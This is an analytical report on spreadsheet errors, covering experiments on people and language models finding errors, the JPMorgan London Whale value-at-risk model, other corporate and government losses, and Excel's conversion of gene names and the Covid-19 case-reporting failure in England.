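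Some kinds of error are much harder to notice than others. In an experiment by Anderson, 65 people with an average of almost seven years' experience looked for 15 planted errors and found 37% of them. About half noticed an incomplete range, but only 15% noticed a number formatted as text. Omissions can be even harder to notice because there may be no wrong cell to look at.

A second reviewer helps catch errors. In one experiment that Powell and colleagues describe, individuals found about a third of the errors and groups found about two-thirds. Three people who each independently found a third would together find 70%, so pooling their lists could explain the result. Groups also build better spreadsheets. In an experiment by Panko and Halverson, 86% of the spreadsheets built by individuals had errors, compared with 27% of those built by groups of three.

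Checking software gives mixed results. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run two programs on the spreadsheets with natural errors, and the programs usefully flagged an error in five of 970 opportunities. But in the audits of 50 spreadsheets, software helped Powell and colleagues find about four-fifths of the errors they recorded. Much of that help came from maps of each sheet that show where a formula breaks the pattern of its neighbours, a feature Aurigemma and Panko didn't test. Such software can show that one column differs from the rest, but it can't detect that the analyst should have subtracted cancelled policies.

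Using a spreadsheet doesn't reliably remove its errors. In an experiment by Teo and Tan, participants changed some of the inputs in spreadsheets they had built earlier. They corrected 39% of their mechanical errors and 30% of their other errors, but made enough new ones to offset the corrections.

Builders rarely think their spreadsheets need more checking. In another experiment, Panko and Featherman asked people how likely they were to have made an error in the spreadsheet they had just built. The median answer was 10%, but 86% had made one. When the researchers told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands. People notice the mistakes they fix as they work but not the ones they miss, so making many corrections may leave them overconfident.

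### Language models as builders and checkers

Language models now build and check workbooks too, and researchers measure their errors much as they measure people's. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reports results for eight models on 321 business tasks. In the financial modeling tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 90% of the necessary cells right, but it got every cell right in only 34% of tasks. The tasks required changes to more than 1,000 cells on average, so if the errors had been independent, almost none of the workbooks would have been fully correct. The model's errors must therefore cluster, as people's do. When asked to find and repair errors without being told where they were, the model fully succeeded in 12% of cases.

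Newer AI models are better at building spreadsheets. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), a test of building financial models, with 77% in October. Scores are higher on short, isolated tasks. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports 91% for his company's agent on an older version of SpreadsheetBench.

Reading someone else's workbook remains difficult. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 questions from professionals, supplying the complete file with each question. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, answered fully correctly in 38% of attempts. The professionals based their questions on work where models had failed them, so the score is probably lower than for ordinary office questions. One model, asked to list the tenancies in a rent workbook that met certain conditions, left out three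 that qualified only through a clause on another sheet. A filter hid one of the three. Someone who read only the answer would have seen no sign that anything was missing.

There is less evidence on checking. The software company Tracelight planted 480 errors in 80 complex workbooks, and according to its *benchmark report*, Claude Opus 4.8 found 37% of them and GPT-5.5 found 31%. Tracelight's own product found 68%, and the company has an obvious interest in that comparison. Both models scored below the 60% that people find in experiments, but those experiments used small spreadsheets. People might do much worse on Tracelight's workbooks, which had about 19 sheets each.

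## The JPMorgan "London Whale" risk model

In 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives while measuring its risk with a model that ran in Excel. Most spreadsheet errors do little damage, and companies seldom publish the details of those that do, but two investigations documented this case. For *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected nearly 90,000 documents and interviewed bank staff and regulators. A Task Force of the bank's own managers had published its account two months earlier. The two accounts largely agree on how the model failed, but the Senate report is harsher about why the bank adopted it.

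JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. By the end of 2011 it held about $350 billion, mostly in safe bonds. It also ran a much riskier Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which the bank described as a way to offset some of its losses if borrowers defaulted. The portfolio's senior trader, Bruno Iksil, worked in London and took such large positions that he became known as the London Whale.

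The portfolio consisted mainly of credit default swaps, which *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) compares to insurance. One party pays a regular premium, and the other promises to pay if a named borrower defaults. Unlike most insurance customers, the buyer doesn't need to own the debt, so traders can use swaps to bet on a company's health. Traders measure a swap's size by its notional amount, which is the sum insured. If an investor pays $5 million a year to protect a $100 million bond, the notional amount is $100 million.

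Iksil bought protection on an index of 100 riskier North American companies and sold protection on an index of 125 safer ones. The premiums he received helped cover those he paid. But in early 2012, the protection he had bought lost value faster than the protection he had sold, so the portfolio lost money.

### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a fixed period, at a stated level of confidence. JPMorgan used one day and 95%. If VaR is $100 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on about five trading days in every 100, or 12 to 13 days a year. VaR doesn't show how much more the bank might lose on those days.

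To calculate VaR, the bank worked out what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of the previous 264 trading days. It then averaged the losses on the worst 33. If daily results follow a bell curve, this average almost exactly equals the loss the bank would exceed on one day in 20. The method assumes that the near future will resemble the past year.

JPMorgan's managers also used VaR to restrain traders. In January 2012 the limit was $95 million for the Chief Investment Office and $125 million for the whole bank. The bank's limit was not much higher because losses in one unit often coincide with gains in another.

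### How the bank got back under its limit

In December 2011 the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief financial officer told the unit to shrink the portfolio to reduce the bank's risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to decide how much capital a bank must hold. But the traders had also been told to keep the chance of profiting from bankruptcies, and they bought more protection in the first weeks of January. On 16 January their purchases took both the unit and the whole bank over their VaR limits, and the breach lasted four days.

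On 20 January the unit's chief risk officer, Irvin Goldman, wrote to the bank's chief risk officer that traders were offsetting some positions every day to reduce the unit's VaR, but that "most importantly" a new model would soon cut it by 44%, to $57 million. The Senate subcommittee found no significant step to reduce VaR apart from the change of model.

Three days later, risk staff asked Dimon and the chief risk officer to raise the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time they expected to have the new model. Both men replied "I approve". Dimon later said he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk managers' recommendation. The portfolio lost $15 million that day and more than $75 million over the last nine days of January.

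The bank approved the new model on 30 January and applied it to the figures for 27 January. The unit's VaR for that day fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions were the same under both models.

The new model produced a lower VaR, so the limit should have been lowered too. Someone at the bank had recommended cutting the unit's limit from $95 million to $70 million when the new model came in, but the bank left it at $95 million. Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office, said that "everything can't happen at once". This left the traders $29 million of room instead of $4 million. Under the old model, each further $1 billion of one index that Iksil was buying added about $1 million to VaR. Even at that rate, the traders could now add about another $29 billion.

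The portfolio's net notional amount, the difference between protection bought and protection sold, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. Reported VaR stayed under the limit throughout. On 6 April it was $68 million, but the old model would have given $192 million, well above the limit for the whole bank.

Drew stopped the trading on 23 March, after the portfolio broke a different limit. The press reported on the "London Whale" two weeks later, and in May the bank went back to its old model. According to Zeissler and colleagues, the bank needed the rest of the year to get out of its positions, because other investors knew what it held and traded against it.

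### Copying, pasting and an unfinished action plan

Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who created the new model, had worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory and helped design chemical reactors, but he had never built a VaR model. Javier Martin-Artajo, Iksil's manager, asked him for one in 2011. Hagan adapted it in about two months from another model he was developing, and he told the subcommittee that he felt rushed.

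Hagan then ran the model himself. Every trading day he entered data by hand into several spreadsheets, which often took hours. He said he never received enough money to build a database that would feed in the data automatically. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes at length from the Task Force's report, which describes the same routine as copying and pasting from one spreadsheet to another. Hagan didn't detect the resulting errors until April or May.

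The Task Force also found that people frequently changed the model's formulas and code without adequate controls. A check in January would therefore have shown little about the same spreadsheets in March, especially since people who revise spreadsheets tend to add new errors while fixing old ones. Hagan had also included a component that nobody had tested or approved. In April one of the unit's risk managers found that a problem with market data had understated VaR by about $10 million for five business days, when the whole bank was close to its limit.

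The bank's Model Review Group, which had to approve new models, knew about some of these weaknesses before the launch. It called the manual process "error prone" and "not easily scalable". It approved the model anyway, on condition that the unit carry out an action plan that included automating the calculation. But the plan had no completion dates, and neither the Model Review Group nor the unit's risk staff checked its progress. The unit never automated the process. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulated JPMorgan's main banking subsidiaries, later concluded that the unit should have completed the plan's essential requirements before using the model.

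The bank normally runs a new model beside the old one for several months and investigates any differences. This time, staff agreed by email that if the January tests looked all right, they would start using the model before the review was complete. The reviewers did little back-testing (comparing a model's past estimates with actual gains and losses) because the unit lacked the data. Someone had compared the two models' totals to produce Goldman's 44% figure, but the subcommittee found no sign that the reviewers had asked why the totals were so far apart. The OCC received copies of emails about the change and asked no questions.

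Hagan might not have been able to answer. He said he never fully understood the old model and so didn't know exactly why his own gave lower results.

### Dividing by the sum

After the losses, the Model Review Group found several errors in the spreadsheets. The best known affected the hazard rate, which is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to default in the near future if it hasn't already done so. The model needed to measure how much these rates moved. Hagan meant to take the change from an old rate *a* to a new rate *b* and divide it by the average of the two:

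(*b* − *a*) / ((*a* + *b*) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead:

(*b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110. The spreadsheet should divide the change, 10, by the average of the two rates, 105, to get 9.5%, but it divides by their sum, 210, and gets 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halves every change. It therefore halves the calculated volatility of the rates, the usual measure of how widely they vary from day to day.

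The error was hard to see because 4.8% is as plausible a daily change as 9.5%. Software that flags formulas unlike their neighbors would probably have missed it if the same wrong formula filled the whole column. A reviewer could have caught it by calculating one change by hand.

In the passage Kwak quotes, the Task Force judged that this mistake had "likely" halved the model's measure of volatility and so reduced VaR. Later accounts tend to omit the "likely". Campbell (2016), in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines*, writes that the error led to a significant understatement of risk. She also says the error was in the calculation of the VaR limits, but managers set those limits, and the formula helped produce the VaR figure they compared with them.

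### How much the spreadsheet caused

The formula halved volatility, but that may not fully explain why the new model halved VaR, because the new model differed from the old one in other ways. For example, Kwak mentions that it gave some rarely traded positions the same price from day to day, which also made them look less volatile than they were.

Risk staff had forecast most of the drop before the model launched. The formula error could still have contributed to it, because the forecast may have come from spreadsheets that already contained the error. To separate the causes, someone would have to rerun the January data with only that formula corrected.

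Hagan's estimate suggests that errors caused much of the drop. He said that his model generally gave results about 20% below the old one's, and when investigators told him about the 50% drop, he mouthed the word "wow". If the intended design had lowered VaR by 20%, the unit's VaR on 27 January would have been about $106 million, still over its normal limit. This depends on his recollection, though, and he had reason to avoid appearing to have built a model to halve the figure.

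Some of the drop may have been justified. In the third quarter of 2012 the bank adopted another model, which put the unit's average VaR $17 million below the old model's figure. By then the bank had been selling off the portfolio for months, so that comparison is only weak evidence about January.

It is even harder to say how much of the loss a correct figure would have prevented. *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate* reported in May 2012 that some experts thought VaR was not to blame, while others thought it had contributed to the losses. Iksil wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR had kept him from buying as much as he wanted in January. The OCC thought the traders would have had to cut their risk if the bank had not hurried the approval. Dimon told Congress that the new model "allowed them to take more risk and it contributed to what happened".

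But the portfolio was losing money before the model changed, and the bank had raised the limit the first time the portfolio breached it. A correct spreadsheet would have produced more breaches, but it would not have predicted the loss, because VaR was the wrong measure for this danger. Even the old model's $192 million was an estimate for one day in an ordinary market, whereas the bank lost $6.2 billion over most of a year, in positions too large to sell quickly.

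Another measure, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, came much closer. It estimated, at 99% confidence, the most the portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress. The estimate rose from about $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion for the positions held on 22 February. When Peter Weiland, the unit's senior market risk manager, saw the new figure on 2 March, he wrote to Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked like "garbage". He later said he meant they were unreliable.

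Weiland had some grounds for doubt. The measure was new, technical problems had stopped the calculations for five weeks, and the result had more than tripled in seven. Its close match with the final loss was also partly luck, since the measure estimates a loss large enough that a worse one should occur in only one year in 100. But the portfolio had grown rapidly in those seven weeks, an obvious reason for the figure to rise. The day before, Martin-Artajo's superior had told him that "we need to win on the methodology". Managers who responded to one high figure by attacking the method might well have done the same with a correct VaR. So the spreadsheet probably made the loss larger, but fixing the formula alone would probably not have prevented it.

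### An honest mistake or a convenient one

The bank presented the episode mainly as a failure of management and operations. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) conceded that the unit's "judgment, execution and escalation" were poor. There is good evidence that the mistake was honest. Work on new models began in 2011, well before the January breaches, and the bank said it wanted to meet forthcoming capital rules. The old model also seems to have overstated risk. Losses should have exceeded VaR on about a dozen days in the previous year, but according to Hagan they never did. In his written description of the new method, Hagan called it conservative and said its known problems would generally raise VaR.

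Yet the unit's managers wanted lower numbers. On 22 December 2011 Martin-Artajo sent Drew a plan to cut the unit's risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, including $7 billion from changing models. The VaR model accounted for $0.5 billion of this. During the January breach Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" in the groups that reviewed models. The Task Force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws. One OCC expert told the subcommittee that it was "no coincidence" that the new model arrived while the traders were buying more.

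Readers have some reason to discount the bank's own account. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, points out that the Task Force said its views on Dimon were consistent with the conclusions Dimon himself had reached. JPMorgan Chase acknowledged in its *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the report, that regulators and others might see the facts differently. But the Task Force supplied much of the most damaging evidence about the spreadsheets, including the formula error.

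The two explanations are compatible. Hagan and the traders could have sincerely believed that the old figure was too high, wanted a lower one, and been slow to question it when they got it. Kwak argues that if the mistake had doubled volatility instead, the unit could not have placed such large bets, and its analysts would have inspected the model to find out why. Errors that let traders take more risk are therefore more likely to go uncorrected.

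Kwak concludes that we should expect banks' VaR to be systematically too low. JPMorgan's old model is a counterexample, since its figures were apparently too high for at least a year. The staff's response fits his argument better, because those who found the old figures too high had the model replaced, while nobody challenged the new model as vigorously when its figures came out low.

### One person and no independent check

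Hagan was still running his model every day, unlike the insurance analyst, whose workbook became unreliable after she left. The bank had formally approved the model and Hagan had written a description of the method, so it was not shadow IT. Of the four faults that people tend to confuse in home-made software, the clearest here was poor understanding, because Hagan knew the model best and could not explain its most important result.

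The bank depended on Hagan to design the model, enter the data and notice when something was wrong. This would have been risky with anyone, because people are unreliable at finding their own spreadsheet errors. It was riskier with Hagan because he reported to the traders' side of the business, which needed a lower risk figure. Keith Stephan, who had designed the old model, was on the unit's risk staff. The bank said its policy allowed a business unit's employee to design the unit's risk model, though this was somewhat unusual.

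A second person could have rebuilt part of the calculation from the same data, without using Hagan's formulas, and compared the answers. Running both models for several months would have given that person time to do it. Although the model had an owner, nobody was responsible for the work needed to make it safe. The bank could have named someone to finish the action plan and refused to use the model until the plan was complete.

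## Other corporate and government losses traced to spreadsheets

Most spreadsheet failures are less fully documented than JPMorgan's. The public evidence is usually a press release, a regulator's letter or newspaper reports, which tend to give the amount but not who built the file. One of the six cases below involved an old program instead of a spreadsheet, and another may have. Some organizations lost money while others only published a wrong figure, so the sums are not all the same kind.

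### Mismatched bids, a changed formula and a wrong date

TransAlta, a Canadian electricity company, used a spreadsheet to prepare bids for New York's auctions of transmission congestion contracts, which protect the holder against the cost of moving power over crowded lines. TransAlta (2003) said its spreadsheet for the May auction "contained mismatched bids", so it had bought more contracts than it intended, at higher prices. It expected to lose US$24 million before tax.

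The company didn't explain how the bids became mismatched, but an example shows why such a mistake is expensive. Suppose a trader means to bid $5 for contract A and $50 for contract B, but the two prices end up in each other's rows. The $5 bid for B probably fails, so the company only misses a purchase. The $50 bid for A wins, perhaps at far more than A is worth. Bids that are too high therefore tend to cause visible losses, while bids that are too low may go unnoticed.

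TransAlta evidently found the error quickly, because it worked throughout May to limit its losses. The final loss also depended on the state of the power lines, which changed the contracts' value every day, so the same mistake might have cost much more or much less with different outages. According to the grid operator, NYISO, TransAlta asked on 12 May for an investigation into that month's outages, alleging that two utilities had a financial incentive to keep lines out of service.

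Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, understated its stockholders' equity in its best-known spreadsheet error. It published the third-quarter results containing the error on 16 October 2003 and corrected them 13 days later. Fannie Mae's *Form 8-K/A* (2003) shows that the correction raised equity by $1,136 million, to $17.5 billion. Net income didn't change, and the company lost no cash through the error.

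The spreadsheet behind Fannie Mae's $1.2 billion error applied an accounting rule that had taken effect only that July. Crowley (2003), in *$1.2 Billion Fannie Error Helps Case for More Oversight*, quotes a statement in which a company executive spoke of "honest mistakes". The immediate cause was an employee's unapproved change to an Excel formula, according to National Mortgage News' *OFHEO IDs 70 Flawed Accting Systems at GSE*. Pryor, in *Fannie Mae $1.2bn honest mistake*, writes that Fannie Mae apparently caught the error while routinely preparing its accounts for filing.

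The error led Fannie Mae's regulator to look at what else the company ran this way. Accounting Today's *OFHEO to Fannie Mae* (2004) reports that in February 2004 the regulator counted more than 70 end-user systems in financial reporting alone. Inman (2004) adds that the regulator found too little documentation and testing, and inadequate backups. Fannie Mae had 30 days to produce a plan for automating these systems or to explain why it should keep any of them.

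Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost NKr980 million, about $92 million, because it miscalculated its benchmark, the mix of investments it measures itself against. As a result, it held slightly too many US bonds, according to a Financial Times article quoted in Ingram's *He entered the wrong date and lost $92 million*. Starling Insights' *How Norges Handles Mistakes* (2024) attributes the loss to one employee's mistake in Excel. The anthropologist Tone Danielsen described the mistake in a report that the fund published in February 2024.

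Accounts of the mistake are second-hand and vary. Mein-MMO's *A company loses 80 million euros due to a small error* reports that the employee typed 1 December instead of 1 November, and that the fund didn't punish them. La Página's *El Banco de Noruega perdió 86 millones de euros por un error* attributes the mistake to a misplaced cell, and reports that the fund found it in February and reversed it. It is unclear how long the error had been there.

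### The West Coast rail franchise

In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport held a competition for the right to run trains on the West Coast Main Line for at least 13 years. In August it announced that it intended to award the contract to First, a transport group, but it cancelled the competition seven weeks later. The department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) traces the collapse to how officials set the size of a loan, using a model the department had built for another purpose. Sam Laidlaw, who led the inquiry, calls it a financial model, so it may not have been a spreadsheet.

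Each bidder set up a separate company with little money of its own, which might fail in an economic downturn. The department could therefore require the bidder's owners to provide a *subordinated loan facility*, a commitment to lend the new company up to a set amount. A larger facility made default less likely, but not every owner would be willing to provide one.

Officials had built the GDP Resilience Model for a different part of the contract, to help decide how much the operator's annual payments to the government would vary with national income (GDP). Around January 2012 the department chose to use it to set the size of the loans as well. Officials would run a bid through the model's 500 economic scenarios and increase the loan until the operator defaulted in no more than 22 of them (4.4%). Laidlaw couldn't establish exactly when or at what level someone chose to reuse the model. Members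 of the project team knew that it had another purpose, but bids were due in May and they were unlikely to have time to build a new one.

Two problems made the loans too small. The model converted the bidders' forecasts into 2010 prices and left its results in those prices, but officials read the results as being in future prices. Because a pound bought more in 2010 than it would in later years, this understated the loans by nearly 50%. Leaving the results unconverted may have done no harm in the model's original use, since constant prices are suitable for comparing scenarios.

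The other problem was that the department used two different figures for how rail revenue responds to GDP. The model assumed that revenue falls by about 1.4% for every 1% fall in GDP, but the department had told bidders that it would use 1.8% to adjust their forecasts. If GDP were 5% lower than expected, revenue would fall by about 7% on the first assumption and 9% on the second, a big difference for an operator with a profit margin of 5%. Ernst & Young, the accountants who tested the model for the inquiry, estimated that at 1.8% the operator could default in about 30% of scenarios, even with the loans the department had asked for. The lower figure came from a newer edition of the industry's forecasting handbook, so it may have been the better one.

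Reusing the model may have done more harm because officials kept it secret than because of errors in its arithmetic. They feared that bidders would challenge a tool built for internal use, so they withheld it and sent out a page of illustrative figures instead. In a note, Virgin, a rival bidder, recorded the project leader as effectively saying that the model was "very basic and would be open to challenge". Virgin was in dispute with the department when it produced the note, but officials expressed the same worry in their own papers.

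A correct model would not have guaranteed a sound decision. The department had committed to setting the loans with the model, but in June a committee of officials set them largely by judgment. After the adjustments that the department's technical consultants recommended, the model put Virgin's loan at zero, but the committee asked Virgin for £40 million. It asked First for £140 million on top of the £60 million of loans and equity already in First's bid. None of the 14 people at the meeting mentioned the guidance that bidders had received.

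Laidlaw found no record that anyone had audited the model, although interviews suggested there had been some internal review. The consultants raised concerns about the process three times, the department's outside lawyers warned officials within days of the committee's meeting, and Virgin wrote to the department to challenge its decisions. Officials still told the minister who approved the award that the loans kept the risk of default at 4.4%.

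The public paid for a competition that produced no contract, so this was a cash loss, but its size is uncertain. The opposition's transport spokeswoman estimated it at "tens of millions of pounds" (Financial Times, 2012). Virgin received a two-year extension (Forster, 2012, *DfT's reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story*). Laidlaw formed no view on whether First would have won without the flaws.

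Laidlaw blamed, among other things, "a culture of limited ownership and ineffective oversight". The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) also found unclear responsibilities and inadequate quality assurance, but the auditors used the same evidence, so their findings are not fully independent of his. Laidlaw sat on the department's board and had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bid, which could have made him lenient, but he held the department responsible and cleared its outside advisers.

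### The Icelandic sale that Excel probably didn't misprice

On 22 March 2022 Iceland's government sold 22.5% of the bank Íslandsbanki to investors for ISK 52.7 billion. Íslandsbanki helped run the sale and collected the bids in Excel. In 105 of the 303 entries, the amount was in a foreign number format or stored as text, so Excel left about ISK 20 billion of bids out of its totals. The bank said two brokers had sent in their clients' bids in this form.

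*Sala á hlut ríkisins í Íslandsbanka 22. mars 2022* (2022), a report by Iceland's national audit office, Ríkisendurskoðun, describes how the auditors found the errors that summer. The state agency in charge of the sale had given them the file as the basis for the price. In October the bank told the auditors that the file was a draft from 19:37 on the evening of the sale. It said staff had fixed the formats at 20:10 and the decision relied on a version saved at 20:36. At the sale price of ISK 117 a share, the draft showed demand of 1.7 times the shares on offer, and the later version showed 2.1 times.

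Euromoney's *No, Iceland did not misprice a privatization because of an Excel snafu* argues that the formatting could not have affected the price. That seems right if the bank's timeline is correct. The advisers chose ISK 117 mainly because they feared that foreign investors would drop out above it. Because of that judgment, the state missed a possible gain of ISK 2.25 billion, the extra amount it would have received at that day's closing price of ISK 122.

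The auditors had a stronger complaint about the agency. It kept using the draft's figures in its answers to them for months, and they concluded that it hadn't known the true level of demand when it set the price. This is plausible, though someone could have seen the right figures that night and sent the wrong file in May.

### Authors and owners

The sixth case is also from Fannie Mae. Accounting rules required it to value loans it meant to sell differently from loans it meant to keep. Falcon (2005) told Congress in *Review of OFHEO's Supplemental Agreement with Fannie Mae* that, at the end of each month, a program written in 1983 had recorded every newly bought loan intended for pooling into securities as one to keep, whatever staff had entered. Fannie Mae discovered the error during a system upgrade in 2004, and the regulator asked it to work out the effect on past results.

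| Case | Effect | Found by | Author still there? | Owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransAlta | Cash loss, US$24 million | The company, within weeks | Probably | Unknown |
| Fannie Mae spreadsheet | Misstatement, $1.1 billion | The company, within 13 days of publication | Probably | Unknown |
| Norway's fund | Investment loss, NKr980 million | The fund, after an unclear delay | Probably | Probably |
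| West Coast | Cost of a cancelled competition | Flaws emerged after about eight months | Unknown | Unclear |
| Íslandsbanki | Probably none | The bank, in 33 minutes by its own account | Yes | Yes, the bank |
| Fannie Mae loan program | Misstatement of unknown size | The company, after 21 years | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the six is a documented case of an orphaned file, meaning one whose author has left and that nobody has taken over. The loan program is the most likely candidate because of its age. At JPMorgan, too, the model's author was still running it.

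Orphaned files may still be risky. A company announcing a loss has little reason to tell investors who built the spreadsheet, so some of the unknowns in the table may be orphaned files. It is also nobody's job to notice errors in an orphaned file, and errors that nobody finds don't become public cases. People found the loan program's error only because they were upgrading the system around it. One old program can't settle the matter, but the lack of an owner may do more to prolong errors than to cause them.

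### What lists of failures leave out

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, which campaigns on these risks, publishes a list of failures that researchers often cite. Thorne and colleagues take three examples from its website. One is TransAlta, which they call "Trans Atlanta Corp." They attribute its loss to cutting and pasting, a detail the company didn't give. In the other two, a Seattle storage company overpaid two executives by $700,000 each, and Florida education officials counted $12 million of a school's cost twice.

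An error appears on such a list only if someone finds it, outsiders learn of it, and it is large or embarrassing enough to report. Companies with public shareholders have to disclose big losses, but a family firm can keep one private. Pryor thinks errors of about half a million are reasonably common and rarely make headlines. The Norwegian loss was about 0.006% of a $1.5 trillion fund. A $1.5 billion fund that lost the same percentage would have lost $92,000, and few newspapers would have covered it.

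Lucky errors are also easy to miss. The Norwegian fund once bought more shares than it had planned and gained NKr582 million when their price rose, according to Sawt Beirut. Its deputy head said that such mistakes were "a little more common than you might think". The extra purchase was a manual error and may not have involved a spreadsheet, but some spreadsheet errors must lead to gains too.

The main limitation of lists of spreadsheet disasters is that they leave out the spreadsheets that work. A Deloitte specialist told Treasury & Risk that some companies were trying to manage 10,000 or even 50,000 spreadsheets. We can't calculate a failure rate from a list without knowing how many spreadsheets are in use and what share of failures becomes public. Suppose organizations rely on a million important spreadsheets, and ten disasters become public in a year. If half of all disasters become public,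 there were 20, or one for every 50,000 spreadsheets. If only one in 100 does, there were 1,000, or one for every 1,000 spreadsheets.

The cases show that an ordinary slip can cost tens of millions at an organization with auditors and formal controls. They can't show how often this happens, or whether spreadsheets fail more often than other software. Audits that choose files before anyone knows whether they are wrong are a better guide to frequency. Like the cases, though, the study of 25 workbooks by Powell and colleagues offers little evidence about orphaned files.

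## Spreadsheet and script failures in science and public health

Companies rarely let outsiders see their spreadsheets, but scientists often publish theirs with their papers. Other researchers can therefore check thousands of these files for errors, rather than only those that drew attention because something had gone wrong.

### Gene names that turned into dates

Human genes have short symbols, some of which look like dates. When someone types SEPT2 (septin 2) into Excel, or opens a text file that contains it, Excel by default converts it to 2 September of the current year and stores that date as a count of days since the start of 1900. A cell filled in during 2016 therefore displays "2-Sep" but holds the number 42615. If the user changes the cell's format to text, it shows 42615, not SEPT2. Once the user saves the file, the symbol is lost, and it can't always be recovered from the date,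 because MARCH1 and MARC1 are different genes and both become 1 March.

Zeeberg and colleagues warned biologists in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004) that Excel can convert gene names into dates and other values. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta measured how often this happened in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016). They downloaded 35,175 Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals, used a program to find gene lists containing converted values, and then opened every suspect file to check it. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one converted name. In the journal that had published the 2004 warning, the rate was 13.8%.

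Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, expected the publicity to have helped. They screened papers from 2014 to 2020 in PubMed Central, a free archive, and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 with gene lists, or 30.9%. The share stayed between 28% and 33% every year, so the warnings seem to have made little difference in either direction. In The Conversation's *Excel autocorrect errors still plague genetic research, raising concerns over scientific rigour*, the researchers wrote that the problem was getting worse, but their data don't really support that. The later study covered many more journals, and its program also detected five-digit numbers such as 42615, which the earlier one had missed. Those numbers accounted for about 16% of the affected files in a sample, so without them the share of papers would have been roughly 26%. The wider choice of journals probably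 explains much of the remaining difference between the studies.

The errors probably change few papers' conclusions, and some geneticists think they hardly matter because only about 30 of the roughly 44,000 human genes are vulnerable. But other scientists reuse these files, and 166 of the 987 affected files in the 2016 study contained nothing else that identified the genes. Ziemann and colleagues also found errors in the first few lines of some files, which suggests that nobody had checked those files properly before publication. Less visible mistakes would have been even more likely to go unnoticed.

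The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which names human genes, decided that advising people to change their Excel settings would never stop gene names from being converted to dates. It changed the names instead, as it explains in *Genenames.org*. The SEPT genes became SEPTIN, MARCH became MARCHF, MARC became MTARC, and DEC1 became DELEC1. This protects new work on human genes if scientists use the new symbols, but older files still contain the old ones. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable gene names across 104 species and other biological groups. Conversions can also depend on the user's language. In one file, TAMM41 was apparently converted to January 1941 because the Finnish word for January is *tammikuu*.

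In October 2023 Microsoft gave all users of up-to-date versions of Excel an option to switch the conversion off. In *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, Fifadra describes how to find the option and notes that it doesn't work while a macro is running. The conversion is still on by default, and a biologist who has never heard of the problem has no reason to look for the option.

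*Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing converted names, reports a small later count. In June 2022, 11 journals published 81 files with gene symbols, and 28 of those files (34.6%) had date errors. Renaming had therefore not ended the problem about two years after the committee announced the new names. The count came too early to test Microsoft's option.

### The missing Covid-19 cases

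Excel's conversion of gene names is mostly a nuisance, but a limit in the same program delayed England's response to thousands of infections. In 2020 laboratories sent positive Covid-19 test results as plain text files to Public Health England (PHE), the national public health agency. According to The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases*, PHE loaded the files into Excel templates, which it uploaded to a central system. That system supplied data for the official statistics and for NHS Test and Trace, whose staff asked infected people whom they had met.

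The templates used XLS, an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows; its 2007 replacement holds more than a million. Each case took up dozens of rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases, and the process dropped the rest. As testing increased in late September, 15,841 positive results, around 15% to 20% of all new cases, went missing from eight days of reports.

PHE discovered the failure on the night of Friday 2 October and passed the cases to the tracers within hours. In *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, the health secretary, Hancock, told Parliament that everyone who tested positive had received the result on time, with an instruction to isolate. But no tracer had asked the late cases for their contacts, whom PHE expected to number about 48,000. The tracers had reached 51% of the late cases by Monday morning and 79% a week later.

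Baroness Harding, who ran Test and Trace, denied in a letter published by the UK Parliament (2020) that "the use of an old format" was the cause. She wrote that some Excel files hadn't been uploaded because they exceeded a size threshold. Other accounts describe rows cut off at the row limit rather than whole files failing. She didn't say what the threshold was, but if it was the row limit, the old format did matter. The committee had also asked what certification the system had gone through, given that people's safety depended on it, and she mentioned none in her reply.

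PHE must have known that the system was outdated. BreakingNews.ie's *Coronavirus cases data issues should never have happened* reports that officials had decided in July to replace it and had awarded the contracts in August. The old system kept running while the number of tests grew. After the failure, PHE's quick fix was to split large files into smaller ones.

### How many infections the delay caused

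Some parts of England lost many more cases than others, which allowed economists to estimate the damage. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, compared 315 local authority districts before and after the failure. They had no list of the late cases by district, so they inferred the numbers from saved copies of the government's public dashboard, which show when people took their tests and when their cases first appeared in the figures. An unusual lag between the two dates in late September meant that a district had probably lost cases.

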